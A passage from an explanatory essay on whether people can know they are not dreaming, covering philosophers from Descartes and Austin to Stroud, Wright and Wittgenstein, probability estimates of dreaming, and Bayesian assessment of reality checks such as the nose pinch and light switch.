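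Soteriou's reply gives waking people something better to go on than a feeling, because real control differs from imagined control and they don't recognise it by a mark that a dream could copy. But it won't satisfy anyone who wants a way to check, since a dreamer may also seem to step back and consider the question calmly. Petkovic (2014) argues in *Lucid Dreams and Dream Skepticism* that Descartes, Williams and Sosa all fail to answer Hobbes for this reason. A dream can give the illusion of coherence, rational judgement or assent, and none of the three philosophers explains how to recognise the real thing. Soteriou's reply is open to the same complaint.

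His premise about sleep is empirical too. Soteriou acknowledges that he hasn't argued for this theory of dreaming and that his conclusions depend on it. Lucid dreamers control some of their thinking, and he suggests that they regain this ability in a limited form. That is plausible, but it means that people who are in control of their thoughts might be awake or having a lucid dream. This isn't a serious problem as long as lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming. The man who solved "5 minus 2" is a bigger problem, because he did the sum on purpose without knowing that he was dreaming.

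### Thinking that only seems sound

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the German philosopher Thomas Grundmann drew on dream research to argue in 2002 that people who notice that they can reflect critically have good reason to think they are awake. Like Williams, he relies on dreamers being poor thinkers, but he also gives waking people a sign to look for.

Windt doubts that people can recognise critical reflection when they have it. In *Dream deception, cognitive corruption, and insight in dreams*, she accepts only part of a common view that thought in dreams works like a light switch. On this view, ordinary dreamers don't realise that they are dreaming because they don't think about it, and they would realise it if they did.

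Her main evidence is pre-lucid dreams, in which people ask whether they are dreaming. Some conclude that they must be awake because they are giving a speech in their underpants, or because they can fly. The reasoning is bad, but it seems sound to the dreamer. Even people who have realised that they are dreaming may try to write the dream down within the dream so that they will remember it in the morning. Windt concludes that people do think in dreams, but that their thinking is often corrupted. People can reason well in a dream, as lucid dreamers show, but they can't recognise from the inside that they are doing so. In her view, dreams deceive people about their own reasoning as well as about the world.

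Hamdo reports that Wolman and Kozmová (2007) found rational thought in many dreams, ranging from simple judgements about cause and effect to abstract reasoning. Sikka and colleagues (2018) woke people from REM sleep and found that many of their dreams were coherent and ordinary. Hamdo cautions that Wolman and Kozmová relied on dream reports, which people may have tidied up after waking, and didn't separate lucid dreams from the rest. He adds that even in orderly dreams, people seem to accept events without checking whether they make sense.

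This evidence counts against the blanket claim that dreamers can't think. Grundmann's argument keeps some force, because most dreamers never ask whether they are awake, so people who ask and think it through carefully already differ from most dreamers. But his sign of being awake must also distinguish waking people from the few dreamers who do ask, and Windt's examples come from that group.

In *Cartesian Epistemology without Cartesian Dreams?*, a commentary on Windt's book *Dreaming*, Ichikawa objects that Windt relies on unstated sceptical assumptions that people may reject. He points to externalist theories, on which knowledge depends on how a belief actually came about, whether or not the believer can show this. An externalist can say that a waking woman who reflects well knows that she is reflecting well, even though a dreamer would wrongly believe the same of herself. On this view,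 the sober man at the party can also know that he is sober if he is really judging by his clear speech, even if a drunk man thinks his own speech is clear.

Much of the disagreement is about whether using an ability that dreamers lack is enough for people to know that they are awake. If it is, Williams, Sosa and Soteriou have each described a way in which they might know it. If people must also be able to tell, from the inside, that they are using the ability and not just seeming to, none of the three has answered the sceptic.

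### Austin and Leite on how dreams differ

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin thought the whole problem started from a factual mistake. In lectures published in 1962, after his death, he denied that dreaming of being presented to the Pope is anything like being presented to the Pope. He wrote that "we all know that dreams are *throughout unlike* waking experiences".

One of Austin's reasons, as Leite reconstructs them, is that people call some waking experiences "dream-like", and the phrase would be meaningless if dreams felt just like waking life. Leite points out that this shows only that typical dreams feel different, so some might not. He is more convinced by a list that Austin gave in a later version of the lectures, in Berkeley in 1958. On that list, dreams have few smells, and dreamers tend to have things happen to them more than they act. A dream is also like a story, in that there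 may be no answer to the question of what the weather was.

Leite compares this ordinary argument from experience with the way people know that cats don't talk. Someone may be able to conceive of a talking cat, but after meeting enough cats they can reasonably conclude that none will talk. In the same way, people who know what dreams are like can notice what their present experience is like and conclude that they are awake. They might be wrong, but Leite thinks knowledge doesn't require that mistakes be impossible. Dreamers miss the differences between dreaming and waking, as drunk people miss their own slurred speech, but people who are awake can still notice those differences.

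Leite also thinks people may rely on what they know about dreams. On Austin's approach, people start from their ordinary beliefs and give one up only when they have a good reason to. The question of whether this is fair to a sceptic who doubts all those beliefs at once also affects sleep science.

The difference Leite relies on most is that dreams lack a full backstory. People who are awake can say how they got where they are, what they are doing there, and how this connects with the rest of their lives. This is Descartes's coherence test, and Hobbes objected that people might dream that everything fits. Leite distinguishes two things Hobbes could have meant. One is that dreamers might be convinced that the scene fits their past without having much of a past in mind, and Leite says he often has dreams like that. The other is that a dream might supply a complete set of false memories, which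 Leite thinks the evidence rules out.

He therefore recommends actually telling the story. His example is a man who is listening to a song while he revises yesterday's lecture notes and drinks the tea he bought last week. The man last heard the song years ago, and he played it on the way to Lake Superior on his honeymoon. The man can't merely be dreaming that he has such a rich story in mind, because anyone who goes through these details has them in mind. Even on Sosa's theory, a dreamer would have to imagine every one of them.

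That step is sound, so the reply depends on whether dreams ever contain so much. Austin's claim that *all* dreams are unlike waking life is probably too strong. In the large Italian comparison, dream reports were on average much more bizarre than waking reports, but the two overlapped. Leite leaves open whether the facts fully support Austin, and Leite's evidence about the backstory comes mostly from his own dreams.

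He also considers only memories that the dream makes up, but dreamers can have real ones. The sleepers who signalled to the laboratory remembered instructions from the evening before, and so did the man with the beeping lamp, who didn't know he was asleep. Suppose Leite's man dreams of waking up in his own bedroom. If his memory is working, he can truthfully recall the tea, the lecture notes and the honeymoon, and his only mistake is thinking that he has woken up. Most dreamers probably remember far too little to do this. How often a dreamer in a false awakening could do it is an empirical question, and the test's reliability depends on the answer.

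## How probable is it that one is dreaming now, and can a check settle it?

Leite settles for good grounds instead of certainty. The strength of those grounds depends on how much of life people spend dreaming and how much more often an experience like the present one comes from waking than from a dream.

In *What is the probability that you are dreaming right now?*, the philosopher Westerhoff estimates how much of life people spend dreaming by counting moments of consciousness, at one per second. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has 57,600 waking seconds a day. If they spend a fifth of the night in REM sleep and dream throughout it, they also have 5,760 dreaming seconds. Westerhoff concludes that the chance of dreaming at any given moment is one in ten. One of his readers pointed out that the total must include the dreaming seconds too, so the odds are one to ten but the chance is one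 in eleven, or about 9%.

The answer depends on what counts as dreaming. According to *Motor learning in lucid dreams*, people actively dream for two hours a night, which makes the odds of dreaming one to eight. Westerhoff leaves out NREM sleep, although people often report experiences from it. If the share of time people spend having experiences in each sleep stage matches the recall rates in Wong and colleagues' database, they have experiences for about five hours a night, and the odds rise to about three to ten. But many of those experiences are stray thoughts that wouldn't mislead anyone about where they are, so one to ten is a reasonable starting point for immersive dreams.

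Time might also pass differently in dreams, but Westerhoff points to the experiments in which lucid dreamers timed ten seconds much as they did when awake. Another reader objected that people often know they are dreaming, so only the dreams that fool them should count. Excluding lucid dreams would hardly change the figure, since there are so few of them.

### What the present moment adds

Westerhoff's figure applies to a moment picked at random from a day and a night. People who wonder whether they are dreaming can also consider what the moment is like.

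In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2014) reports that, sitting in his office, he is about 99.9% confident that he is awake, "give or take an order of magnitude". That puts the chance that he is dreaming between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. One reason is that he sees his screen and cluttered desk, hears the motorway and feels the keys in detail, whereas he thinks dreams are sketchy, like daydreams. His surroundings are also ordinary and stable, and he remembers walking across campus after lunch to get there.

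He is not quite certain that he is awake because he seems to remember false awakenings in which he judged himself awake in an ordinary, stable world. He also knows that some dream researchers think dreams can be just like waking life. Some philosophical arguments would justify complete confidence, but he doesn't trust any of them enough. He would bet a lot of money that he is awake, but he wouldn't risk his whole retirement fund to win a dollar.

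He starts with a 20% chance that he is wrong about what dreams are like in general and, if he is, a 20% chance that he often dreams of ordinary scenes like this one, which makes 4%. Even then he would usually be awake when he had such an experience, so he multiplies by 5%. He halves the result because he is unsure how to assign probabilities in such cases, and halves it again "just to be skeptical about skepticism". The product is 0.05%, which he treats as roughly 0.1%.

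Westerhoff and Schwitzgebel disagree less than their figures suggest. Schwitzgebel estimates that he would be dreaming 5% of the time if dreams were often just like his afternoon in the office, which isn't far from Westerhoff's 9%. Schwitzgebel's final figure is much lower because he thinks dreams are probably not like that.

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two estimates. In terms of odds, it reads:

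**odds of dreaming after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence in a dream ÷ chance of the evidence when awake)**

Schwitzgebel's odds of one to a thousand are a hundredth of Westerhoff's one to ten. For the odds to fall that far, moments like the one in the office would have to occur about 100 times as often in an hour of waking life as in an hour of dreaming.

People disagree about whether ordinary experience is strong evidence of being awake. Some say that they never dream of spending five minutes eating a salad or reading a web page closely, so doing either is excellent evidence that they are awake. A dreamer wouldn't notice that such experiences were missing, but this doesn't weaken the evidence, because the experiences are still unlikely in a dream. Others remember dreams in which they took a vivid sight as proof that they were awake, and they trust only tests.

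Both sides may be describing their own dreams accurately. The factor of 100 is an estimate for one person, and it would be far too high for the woman who dreamt of ordinary working days several times a week.

Some of Schwitzgebel's reasons are also better than others. *Sensational Dreams* (Van der Heijden, Thevis and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,476 dream diaries that asked directly about each sense. Sight was the most common, followed by hearing and touch, while smell and taste were rare. Most dreams involved several senses, so seeing, hearing and feeling at once is weak evidence of being awake. The amount of detail may be better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1992 study suggesting that dream images resemble waking sight but have duller colours and less detailed backgrounds.

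### What a passed check is worth

A reality check is a test of whether one is dreaming, such as trying to breathe through a pinched nose. Bayes's rule shows how much the result should change a person's confidence that they are dreaming. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose a check exposes a dream 70% of the time, so a dreamer who tries it passes 30% of the time, and a waking person always passes. If someone's odds of dreaming are one to ten before the check, passing lowers them to three to a hundred.

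- The chance of passing in a dream, divided by the chance of passing when awake, is 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3.
- The odds of dreaming fall from 1 to 10 to 0.3 to 10, which is the same as 3 to 100.
- The chance of dreaming is therefore 3 in 103, or 2.9%, down from 9.1%.

If the person had failed, they would have known that they were dreaming, because in this example nobody fails while awake.

This calculation assumes that people are as likely to try the check in an hour of dreaming as in an hour of waking. If dreamers seldom think of checking, then checking is itself evidence of being awake. But some people wonder whether they are dreaming only when something strange happens, which may be more common in their dreams. If so, their wish to check is evidence that they are dreaming. Westerhoff makes this point when he says that, outside philosophy tutorials, people who are awake rarely wonder whether they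 are awake.

| How often the person checks in an hour of dreaming, compared with an hour of waking | Odds of dreaming when they decide to check | Odds after passing | Chance of dreaming after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 1 to 10 | 3 to 100 | 2.9% |
| 100 times less often | 1 to 1,000 | 3 to 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 5 times more often | 5 to 10 | 15 to 100 | 13% |

Two people who pass the same check can have very different chances of dreaming, such as 13% and 0.03%, depending on their habits. Someone who checks because they have been reading about scepticism is probably closest to the middle row.

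If people rarely think to try the check while dreaming, it is more reassuring when they are awake but less useful for detecting dreams. Someone who tries it in one dream in a hundred will detect only seven dreams in a thousand.

### Do dreamers think of checking?

People who want lucid dreams try to solve this problem by asking themselves during the day whether they are dreaming. *Combining Wake-Up-Back-to-Bed with Cognitive Induction Techniques* traces the method to a ten-step guide that Paul Tholey published in 1982.

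A week or two of reality testing doesn't seem to be enough to make lucid dreams more frequent. *Findings From the International Lucid Dream Induction Study* reports on 355 people who kept a dream log for a week and then practised one of six combinations of techniques for another week. Those who checked more often during the day did not have more lucid dreams, and many complained that the checks were burdensome and hard to remember. *Testing the effectiveness of two lucid dream induction methods* found no significant benefit from reality testing either. The best predictor of lucid dreams was how many a person had before the study.

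Some studies that lasted three or eight weeks had better results. The researcher Denholm Aspy suggested to Live Science, in *Scientists Want to Help You Have Lucid Dreams*, that the participants in his own study hadn't had time to make checking enough of a habit to think of it in a dream.

These studies counted lucid dreams, so they can't show how often dreamers tried a check and wrongly concluded they were awake. To find that out, researchers have to look at what happens when a dreamer tries a particular check.

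### Locke's fire and the pinch

Locke suggested that anyone who suspects they are only dreaming of a glass furnace should put a hand in it, and may then "be wakened into a certainty greater than he could wish". Pinching oneself is a milder version of the same test. The test should work if dreams can't contain real pain. One might expect that they can't if dreaming is a kind of imagining, because imagining a burn doesn't hurt as a burn does.

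Philosophers argued about this in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly without evidence. Noigroup, an organisation that teaches about pain, reports that when someone defended the pinch test, Hodges and Carter replied that a sleeper could moan and writhe, then wake up sweating and exhausted and describe a horrible dream.

*Pain in Dreams* (Nielsen, 1993) described dreams of pain from sleep laboratory experiments in which researchers stimulated people's bodies during REM sleep. According to Noigroup, the researchers used themselves as subjects and inflated a cuff above the knee, and 13 of the 42 dreams they reported included pain. A later paper, *Pain in dreams* (2011), explains that researchers have since given up the assumption that pain proves a person is awake.

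The cuff experiment is weaker evidence against the pinch test than it seems, because the cuff really was squeezing the sleeper's leg. In most of these dreams, people felt the same pain that they still felt after waking. A dreamt pinch doesn't touch the sleeper's body, so the test fails only if people can feel pain in a dream when nothing outside the dream causes it.

Dreamers can sometimes feel pain, but they seldom report it. Zadra and colleagues found 18 explicit mentions of pain in 3,045 dream reports written at home (0.6%), and only one person had a matching pain in waking life. In another experiment, researchers inflated cuffs on sleepers' hands. Only two of 251 dreams from REM sleep contained pain, both from periods without stimulation.

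Most dreams contain no injury, so we wouldn't expect them to contain pain, and its absence doesn't show that a pinch would expose 99.4% of dreams. To assess the pinch, we would need to know how often it hurts when a dreamer deliberately tries it, and none of these studies counted that. A dreamer who expects it to hurt may well feel that it does. Schwitzgebel pinched himself and felt a vivid sting, but he isn't sure he couldn't dream one.

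A hard pinch that *doesn't* hurt is much stronger evidence, because it almost never happens to people who are awake. Another disadvantage of Locke's version is that it does the most harm to people who are awake.

### Breathing through a pinched nose

Of the popular checks, pinching the nose and trying to breathe has the clearest physical basis. Pinching the nose in a dream leaves the real nose open, and the diaphragm keeps working in REM sleep, so the sleeper goes on breathing and air seems to pass through the closed nose in the dream. Some lucid dreamers prefer to close their lips and try to inhale. People can do either check immediately and without equipment.

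The evidence for the nose-pinch check is anecdotal. Its users say they can always breathe through a pinched nose in dreams and never when awake, but they are a few enthusiasts recalling their successes.

The check could fail if the sleeper's real breathing follows the dream. Hearne found that lucid dreamers could deliberately change how fast they breathed, and the dreamers in Konkoly and colleagues' study signalled to the laboratory by sniffing. A dreamer who pinches their nose and expects no air might therefore stop breathing for a moment and get the same result as someone awake. A dreamer could also misread the result. One person who dreams of being underwater says that they can't tell in the dream whether they are holding their breath, although they know they are breathing.

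### Reading something twice

A dreamer who looks away from a page and back may find that the words have changed, because no ink holds them in place as it does on a real page. Schwitzgebel thinks of writing in his own dreams as unstable, and many guides to lucid dreaming recommend rereading text to check whether one is dreaming.

*To Sleep Perchance to Read* gives instructions for an experiment to test whether written words change when a lucid dreamer rereads them. The dreamer finds a sign of one to four words and reads it aloud, then looks at their hand and repeats the words twice. They look back, intending and expecting the words to be the same, and read them again. If the words have changed, the dreamer memorises both versions and, ideally, wakes up to write a report. If the words are the same, they look away again.

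The instruction to expect no change matters because people who have read that text changes in dreams may dream that it does. The experiment tests the check fairly in lucid dreams, but lucid dreamers already know they are dreaming and are watching closely. Non-lucid dreamers might never look back at the sign, forget what it said the first time, or notice a change and explain it away.

### Switching on a light

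Hearne noticed that people often mentioned being unable to switch on a light in a dream, and asked eight lucid dreamers to try. He kept them apart so that they couldn't influence one another's reports. Six found that the light wouldn't work properly, and one couldn't find a switch. The eighth got the light to come on, but only after she had covered her eyes in the dream, which made the scene disappear. Hearne suggested that dream images have a maximum brightness, and that when a dreamer tries to do something that would exceed it, a reason for the failure, such as a broken light, appears in the dream.

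Six out of eight is 75%, close to the invented 70%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. In a follow-up, *Effects of Performing Certain Set Tasks in the Lucid-Dream State*, Hearne gave 70 lucid dreamers a set of tasks. Sixteen reported on the light, which was again often difficult to switch on. Nine tried other electrical appliances and also had trouble, which a limit on brightness doesn't obviously explain.

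There are also clear exceptions. One person in the follow-up switched on a light without the scene getting darker first. *Switching On a Light While Lucid* (Tart, 1982) describes an ordinary dream in which Tart flipped a wall switch and a row of fluorescent lights came on in an already fairly bright room. Worsley, the first person to signal from a lucid dream in Hearne's laboratory, found that the light came on smoothly over about three seconds. He thought there might be a limit on how fast a dream image can change, and that the light often fails because dreamers start to expect it to.

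If Worsley is right, someone who is sure the light will work may pass the check while dreaming. That includes most people who don't suspect they are asleep.

The check can also fail when a person is awake, because bulbs burn out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a switch fails 75% of the time in dreams and once in 200 tries in waking life. A failure then multiplies the odds of dreaming by 150. If the odds start at one to ten, they become 15 to 1, and the person is probably dreaming. But for somebody who shares Schwitzgebel's confidence, the odds start at one to a thousand and rise only to about one to seven, so that person is probably awake.

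### Picturing a second scene

Gregory's *Imagining a Way Out of Dream Skepticism* proposes a check that needs no equipment. Someone looks at the room and tries to picture something else, such as a forest, while still seeing the room. If Gregory is right about dreams and mental images, a dreamer can't do both at once.

In principle, this check is the most promising of the five because it relies on a limit that should apply to every dream, if the theory is right, rather than on a feature that dreams merely tend to have. But its premises are uncertain. To rule out dreaming, it needs the premise that people can have only one sensory experience at a time in a dream. In a later paper, *Is it Possible to Have Episodic Memories During Non-Lucid Dreams?*, Gregory says only that this is "probably" so, and that having two distinct sensory experiences at once in a dream is "very doubtful".

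Macpherson (2024), in *Perception in Dreams*, argues that dreams can contain elements of real perception and that a person can dream and perceive at the same time. If so, a sleeper might see a real light through their eyelids, as the dreamers in the German laboratory did, and also picture something else, which would let them pass the check while asleep.

The check can also give a false alarm. People with aphantasia often see images in their dreams but can't picture things at will, so they would fail the visual version while awake. Some might pass the same check with sounds.

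Lucid dreamers could test Gregory's premise by trying to picture a second scene and sniffing to report whether the first one disappeared, much as Konkoly's participants reported what they saw when they closed their eyes in a dream. If it did, this would support the check in lucid dreams, but a non-lucid dreamer might still mistake one scene replacing another for holding both in mind.

### Asking somebody else

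*To be or not to be hallucinating* suggests a check for people who see strange things and want to know whether they were awake at the time. They describe what they see to another person, who later confirms that the conversation took place and that the speaker wasn't talking in their sleep. This is a good way to sort out a past experience, and doctors could use it with patients. But the confirmation comes too late to help someone who is wondering whether they are dreaming now, and a person might also dream the confirmation.

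### How far a check can move someone

Passing a check can be fairly weak evidence of being awake. The check in the invented example cuts the odds of dreaming to a little under a third, while Schwitzgebel's look around his office cuts them to about a hundredth. If he is roughly right about dreams, an ordinary detailed scene is much better evidence of being awake than passing a check that dreamers pass 30% of the time. Failing a check can be much more informative than passing it, provided that waking people almost never fail.

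Several checks together help only if they miss different dreams. If three checks each miss 30% of dreams independently, a dreamer passes all three only 2.7% of the time, and the odds that one is dreaming fall from 1 to 10 before the checks to about 1 to 370 after them. But the checks may miss the same dreams, and in the worst case the second and third add nothing. For example, a dreamer who firmly believes they have woken up in their own bedroom may expect the pinch to hurt and the light to come on.

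A check may still be worth trying when there is little to lose. Schwitzgebel imagines a prisoner about to be executed, and says people dream of such scenes much more often than they live through them. The prisoner might try to imagine the executioner turning into a dog. This might work if the prisoner is dreaming, and if not, the prisoner has lost nothing. But Schwitzgebel says that somebody who is at least 99% sure of being awake shouldn't give up a real chance of escape to try it.

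All these calculations depend on people reading the result correctly. Suppose that half of the dreamers whom the check should expose misread the result and think they have passed. Then 65% of dreamers believe they have passed, and a person who starts with odds of one to ten that they are dreaming, and believes they have passed, still has a 6% chance of dreaming. If every dreamer who tried the check believed they had passed, passing would be no evidence of being awake, and the chance would stay at 9%.

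Even the 9% comes from sleep recordings and from memories of what they showed. Someone with the Now Dreaming Doubt may accept this evidence and question only the present moment, in which case they can use 9% as their starting odds. The evidence isn't available to someone with the Always Dreaming Doubt, who therefore has no starting odds for a check to change.

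## Does every scientific test assume that the scientists are awake?

Researchers who record sleep are as vulnerable to the Always Dreaming Doubt as anyone else. A technician scoring a night's sleep assumes that she is seeing accurately, that she remembers the scoring rules correctly and that there is a screen in front of her. If she is dreaming, she may be wrong about all three.

In a reply to the philosopher Lana Kühle, dream researchers listed their most important assumptions: that a real world exists, that REM dreams exist, that "healthy awake humans are able to make valid statements about knowing and feeling", and that researchers can reliably identify whatever restricts this ability, such as grogginess after waking.

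Experiments can support or weaken most of these assumptions. Eye signals from lucid dreamers support the assumption that REM dreams exist. The assumption that people's statements are valid holds only up to a point, since healthy people woken from NREM sleep said about half the time that they had been awake. But nobody can test whether there is a real world, because a researcher has to believe that her laboratory is real before she can do an experiment in it. The researchers also assume, without listing it, that they were awake when they collected and read their data.

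### How the circle works

Stroud (1984), in *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism*, argues that no test could help the technician if Descartes is right about what knowledge requires. Descartes never spelled the reasoning out, so Barry Stroud does it for him:

1. Someone who dreams that a thing is so doesn't thereby know it, even if it is true. Stroud repeats a story about a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt that he was speaking in the House of Lords and woke to find that he was.
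2. So people know something through their senses only if they also know that they aren't dreaming it. This is Descartes's condition.
3. Suppose there is a test that only waking people pass. To use it, people must know that passing goes with being awake. That is a fact about the world, so by Descartes's condition they must have known that they weren't dreaming when they learned it.
4. Suppose they do somehow know it. They must also know that they have carried out the test and passed, and people can dream of passing a test, as Hobbes told Descartes.
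5. To rule this out, they need a second test to show that they didn't dream the first, and a third to show that they didn't dream the second. However many they carry out, they haven't checked the last one.

The third step is easy to overlook. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers wrote that they could feel fear, pride and shame in dreams but never sharp pain, and asked why pinching themselves and feeling pain didn't prove they were awake. Maitzen (2014) replied that the reader was relying on facts about what happens in dreams and in waking life. Anybody who has such facts can already tell the two apart, and so doesn't need the proof.

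The calculations about reality checks avoid the fourth step but not the third. They use only the fact that a person *seems* to have passed a check and the rate at which dreamers seem to pass. But somebody had to find out that rate, and the person has to remember it.

Stroud argues only that people can't accept Descartes's condition and also hope to meet it, which leaves open whether the condition is right. Hardly anyone disputes that dreamers don't know, from their dreams, what is around them. Descartes's condition is a stronger claim, because it implies that even people who are awake don't know what is around them unless they know that they aren't dreaming.

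Everyday examples make the condition seem natural. A birdwatcher who sees something yellow doesn't know that it is a goldfinch if, for all she knows, it could be a canary. A man who has taken a hallucinogenic drug and sees a heap of leaves on his bed must rule out a hallucination before he can know what is there.

The rule behind such examples is hard to state, though. People can't be required to rule out everything that conflicts with what they know, because then anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would have to know every theorem. To cover the leaves, the rule must be roughly that people have to rule out whatever they know would prevent them from knowing. Dreaming would prevent them, so if people followed this rule, nobody would know anything about the world around them. Stroud doubts that any such rule describes how people proceed in everyday life.

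### Chemists are in the circle too

Wright (1991), in *Scepticism and Dreaming*, gives the circle a more general form. If people have to carry out a procedure properly to justify a belief, it can't justify that belief any better than they are already justified in thinking that they carried it out properly. In Wright's example, the more reason someone has to think that they measured a skirting board carelessly, the less they should trust the result. The same goes for pinching oneself to check that one is awake, because a person can't be justified in thinking that they really did the pinching unless they are justified in thinking that they didn't dream it.

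Under this principle, a chemist who reads a thermometer must also be justified in thinking that she didn't dream the reading. *Facts and certainty* (Wright, 2018) lists dreaming with other possibilities that seem untestable, such as that there is no material world or that no one else is conscious. A sceptic who rejects LaBerge's results because LaBerge might have been dreaming has just as much reason to reject the boiling point of alcohol. The objection is therefore no reason to trust sleep science less than chemistry.

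Sleep researchers use the difference between waking and sleep in order to study it, but this doesn't make sleep science a special case. An optician uses her eyes to read a patient's score on an eye test, which would be a flaw only if she used the score to show that her own eyes were good. Similarly, LaBerge's recordings would be circular as evidence that LaBerge was awake, but he offered them as evidence about his sleepers.

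Sceptics need some waking knowledge as well, if they appeal to dreams that people have really had. In *A Dilemma for Skeptics*, Maitzen (2010) argues that they must choose between two weak positions. If they say only that one could conceivably be dreaming, they don't threaten ordinary knowledge, because people can know things even when a mistake is conceivable. If they say that people really do have convincing dreams, they face the old objection that to know this, somebody must already have told dreaming from waking, which sceptics claim nobody can do.

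G. E. Moore had made a similar complaint, that a philosopher who can't know he is awake may only be dreaming that dreams have occurred. Carol White and Thomas Gillespie pointed out that in that case at least one dream has occurred, the one he is having. Stephen Maitzen accepts their point against Moore. His own version of the complaint is that people who can't ever tell that they are awake have no grounds for thinking that dreams are a worse guide to the world than waking experience is.

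Stroud would choose the first position. In his view, Descartes needs only the possibility of dreaming, and could have had the same worry even if he had never dreamed. So Maitzen's dilemma works best against sceptics who cite evidence. For example, the finding that more than 95% of dreams fool the dreamer comes from people describing their dreams after waking. A sceptic can't use it while doubting that anyone has ever been awake.

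### Moore's pencil

In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1939) held up one hand and then the other to prove that things exist outside the mind. He admitted that he couldn't prove he wasn't dreaming. He thought he had conclusive evidence that he was awake but couldn't say what all of it was, and he held that people can know things they can't prove.

In another lecture, *Certainty*, Moore agreed with sceptics that if he doesn't know he isn't dreaming, he doesn't know he is standing up. But he said that this "cuts both ways", because he could equally argue that he does know he is standing up and therefore knows he isn't dreaming. Both arguments rely on the premise he shares with sceptics, so people have to decide which argument's other premise is more credible.

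Moore compared such starting points in *Four Forms of Scepticism*. Bertrand Russell had written that people can reject the idea that life is one long dream only by analogy or induction, neither of which gives complete certainty. According to Moore, Russell's doubt about whether this is a pencil depends on four assumptions:

- Moore doesn't know immediately that it is a pencil.
- It doesn't follow logically from anything that he knows immediately.
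- His belief must therefore rest on analogy or induction.
- Nothing that rests on analogy or induction is certain.

Moore rejected only the last of the four, but he was less sure of any of them than he was that the object in front of him was a pencil. A sleep researcher can likewise be surer that there is a recording in front of her than she is of Descartes's condition that knowledge requires ruling out dreams. This seems reasonable, since Stroud himself has trouble stating the rule behind the condition.

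Moore claimed only that his argument was as good as the sceptic's. He also conceded that if it is logically possible to have all the experiences and memories he was having and still be dreaming, he couldn't know that he was awake. He doubted that this was possible, and said that nobody had given a reason to think it was. The sleepers who remembered the laboratory's instructions during a dream provide a partial reason. None of them is known to have had a waking person's full set of memories, but it is hard to see why that would be logically impossible.

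### Knowledge without a certificate

Reliabilists, who are externalists, reject Descartes's condition. They hold that people know something if they came to believe it in a way that reliably leads to the truth. On this view, a technician who is awake and reads the screen correctly knows that the woman she is watching is in REM sleep. She doesn't first have to establish that she isn't dreaming, just as a good thermometer gives the right temperature even if nobody has checked it. Maitzen adds that a person can know they have hands without having the concept of knowledge, so knowing something can't require knowing that one knows it.

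Wright objects that this only moves the doubt. Even if the technician knows that the woman is asleep, a sceptic can ask what reason the technician has to think that she knows it, and the point of reliabilism is to allow knowledge without such a reason. Reliabilists could reply that the technician's belief that she knows is reliable too. That may well be true, but only if she is awake. Scientists can accept an answer of that form, since they need knowledge and not a proof that they have it. A person with the Now Dreaming Doubt can't, because they are asking whether they are awake.

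### Can a dreamer mean anything by "I am dreaming"?

In *On Certainty*, published after his death, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1969) calls the argument "I may be dreaming" senseless. If he is dreaming, he says in remark 383, then he is dreaming the remark too, and even dreaming that the words mean something. He wrote these notes in the year and a half after a 1949 stay in America with Malcolm, who later denied that dreams are experiences. Their conversations had revived his interest in Moore's claims to know things.

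He returned to the subject in the book's last remark, 676, which he wrote two days before he died. There he compares a dreamer who says "I am dreaming" with a dreamer who says "it is raining" while it happens to be raining. He thinks neither is right, even if the noise of the rain has got into the dream.

Readers disagree about what is wrong with the dreamer's words. Segatto (2023), in *Cartesian Skepticism, Kantian Skepticism, and the Dreaming Hypothesis*, describes a common view, which Avrum Stroll defended, that people state something only if they are awake and mean it, so a sleeper who says "I may be dreaming" has stated nothing. Segatto thinks this view attributes the problem to a clash between the words and the speaker's situation, and so can't explain what is wrong when a dreamer says "it is raining", which doesn't clash with being asleep. He concludes that nothing gives a dreamer's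 words a meaning in the first place.

On either reading, dreamers can't say anything true, but the evidence from lucid dreams counts against this. Love of All Wisdom's *A quick look at On Certainty* (2010), a blog post, objects that lucid dreamers are right when they judge that they are dreaming. Laboratory evidence strengthens this objection. LaBerge's sleepers had agreed while awake that two left-right eye sweeps would mean "I am dreaming". The researchers knew what the signal meant, so its meaning was not just part of the dream.

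A narrower version of Wittgenstein's point still holds. People who doubt even whether their own thoughts make sense can no longer rely on the reasoning that led them to doubt.

### Wright's argument from "maundering"

Wright builds a reply on this idea. He reconstructs the sceptic's argument with two premises. The first is that nobody can be justified in believing that they aren't dreaming, which the principle about procedures supports. The second is that people can work out that, if they are learning something by looking, they aren't dreaming. He also allows the sceptic to assume that anyone who is justified in a belief can be justified in believing that they are justified, and in believing whatever follows from what they justifiably believe. So a person who was justified in believing something by looking could work out that they weren't dreaming. Since nobody can be justified in believing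 that, nobody is ever justified in believing anything by looking.

Wright then imagines a state that he calls maundering. It feels entirely normal to the person in it, but it rules out sound reasoning as well as perception. Everything in the sceptic's argument carries over:

1. Nobody can be justified in believing that they aren't maundering, because they might be maundering through any check.
2. People can work out that, if they are learning something by reasoning, they aren't maundering.
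3. So nobody is ever justified in believing anything by reasoning.

But people can learn the second line only by reasoning. If the conclusion is true, nobody can be justified in accepting that line, so the argument can't justify its conclusion. Wright concludes that the parallel argument about dreaming, which has the same kind of support, can't justify its conclusion either.

He had first tried the argument with dreaming itself. Mathematicians sometimes dream of proofs that turn out to be gibberish, which suggests that dreamers can't reason. But he recognised that this happens only in some dreams, and the sleeper who solved "5 minus 2" supports this. So he had to invent a state that excludes reasoning by definition.

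One objection to Wright is that people who doubt their own reasoning have no right to follow his argument. He answers that nobody has given them grounds for that doubt, only an argument that defeats itself. *Scepticism and dreaming* (2001) rejects his reply on two other grounds. It argues that by Wright's own standards it is unclear whether there was a sceptical argument to defeat, and that if there was one, he hasn't answered it adequately.

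Wright says that even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't show that he is justified in thinking he is awake. He claims only that nobody can undermine people's trust in their faculties by imagining an impairment that they couldn't detect. He suspects that some justifications are *unearned*. People may be entitled to believe they are awake because of the place this belief has in all their thinking, and not because they have checked. If so, scientists don't need to check that they are awake before assuming it.

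### Is there any neutral ground?

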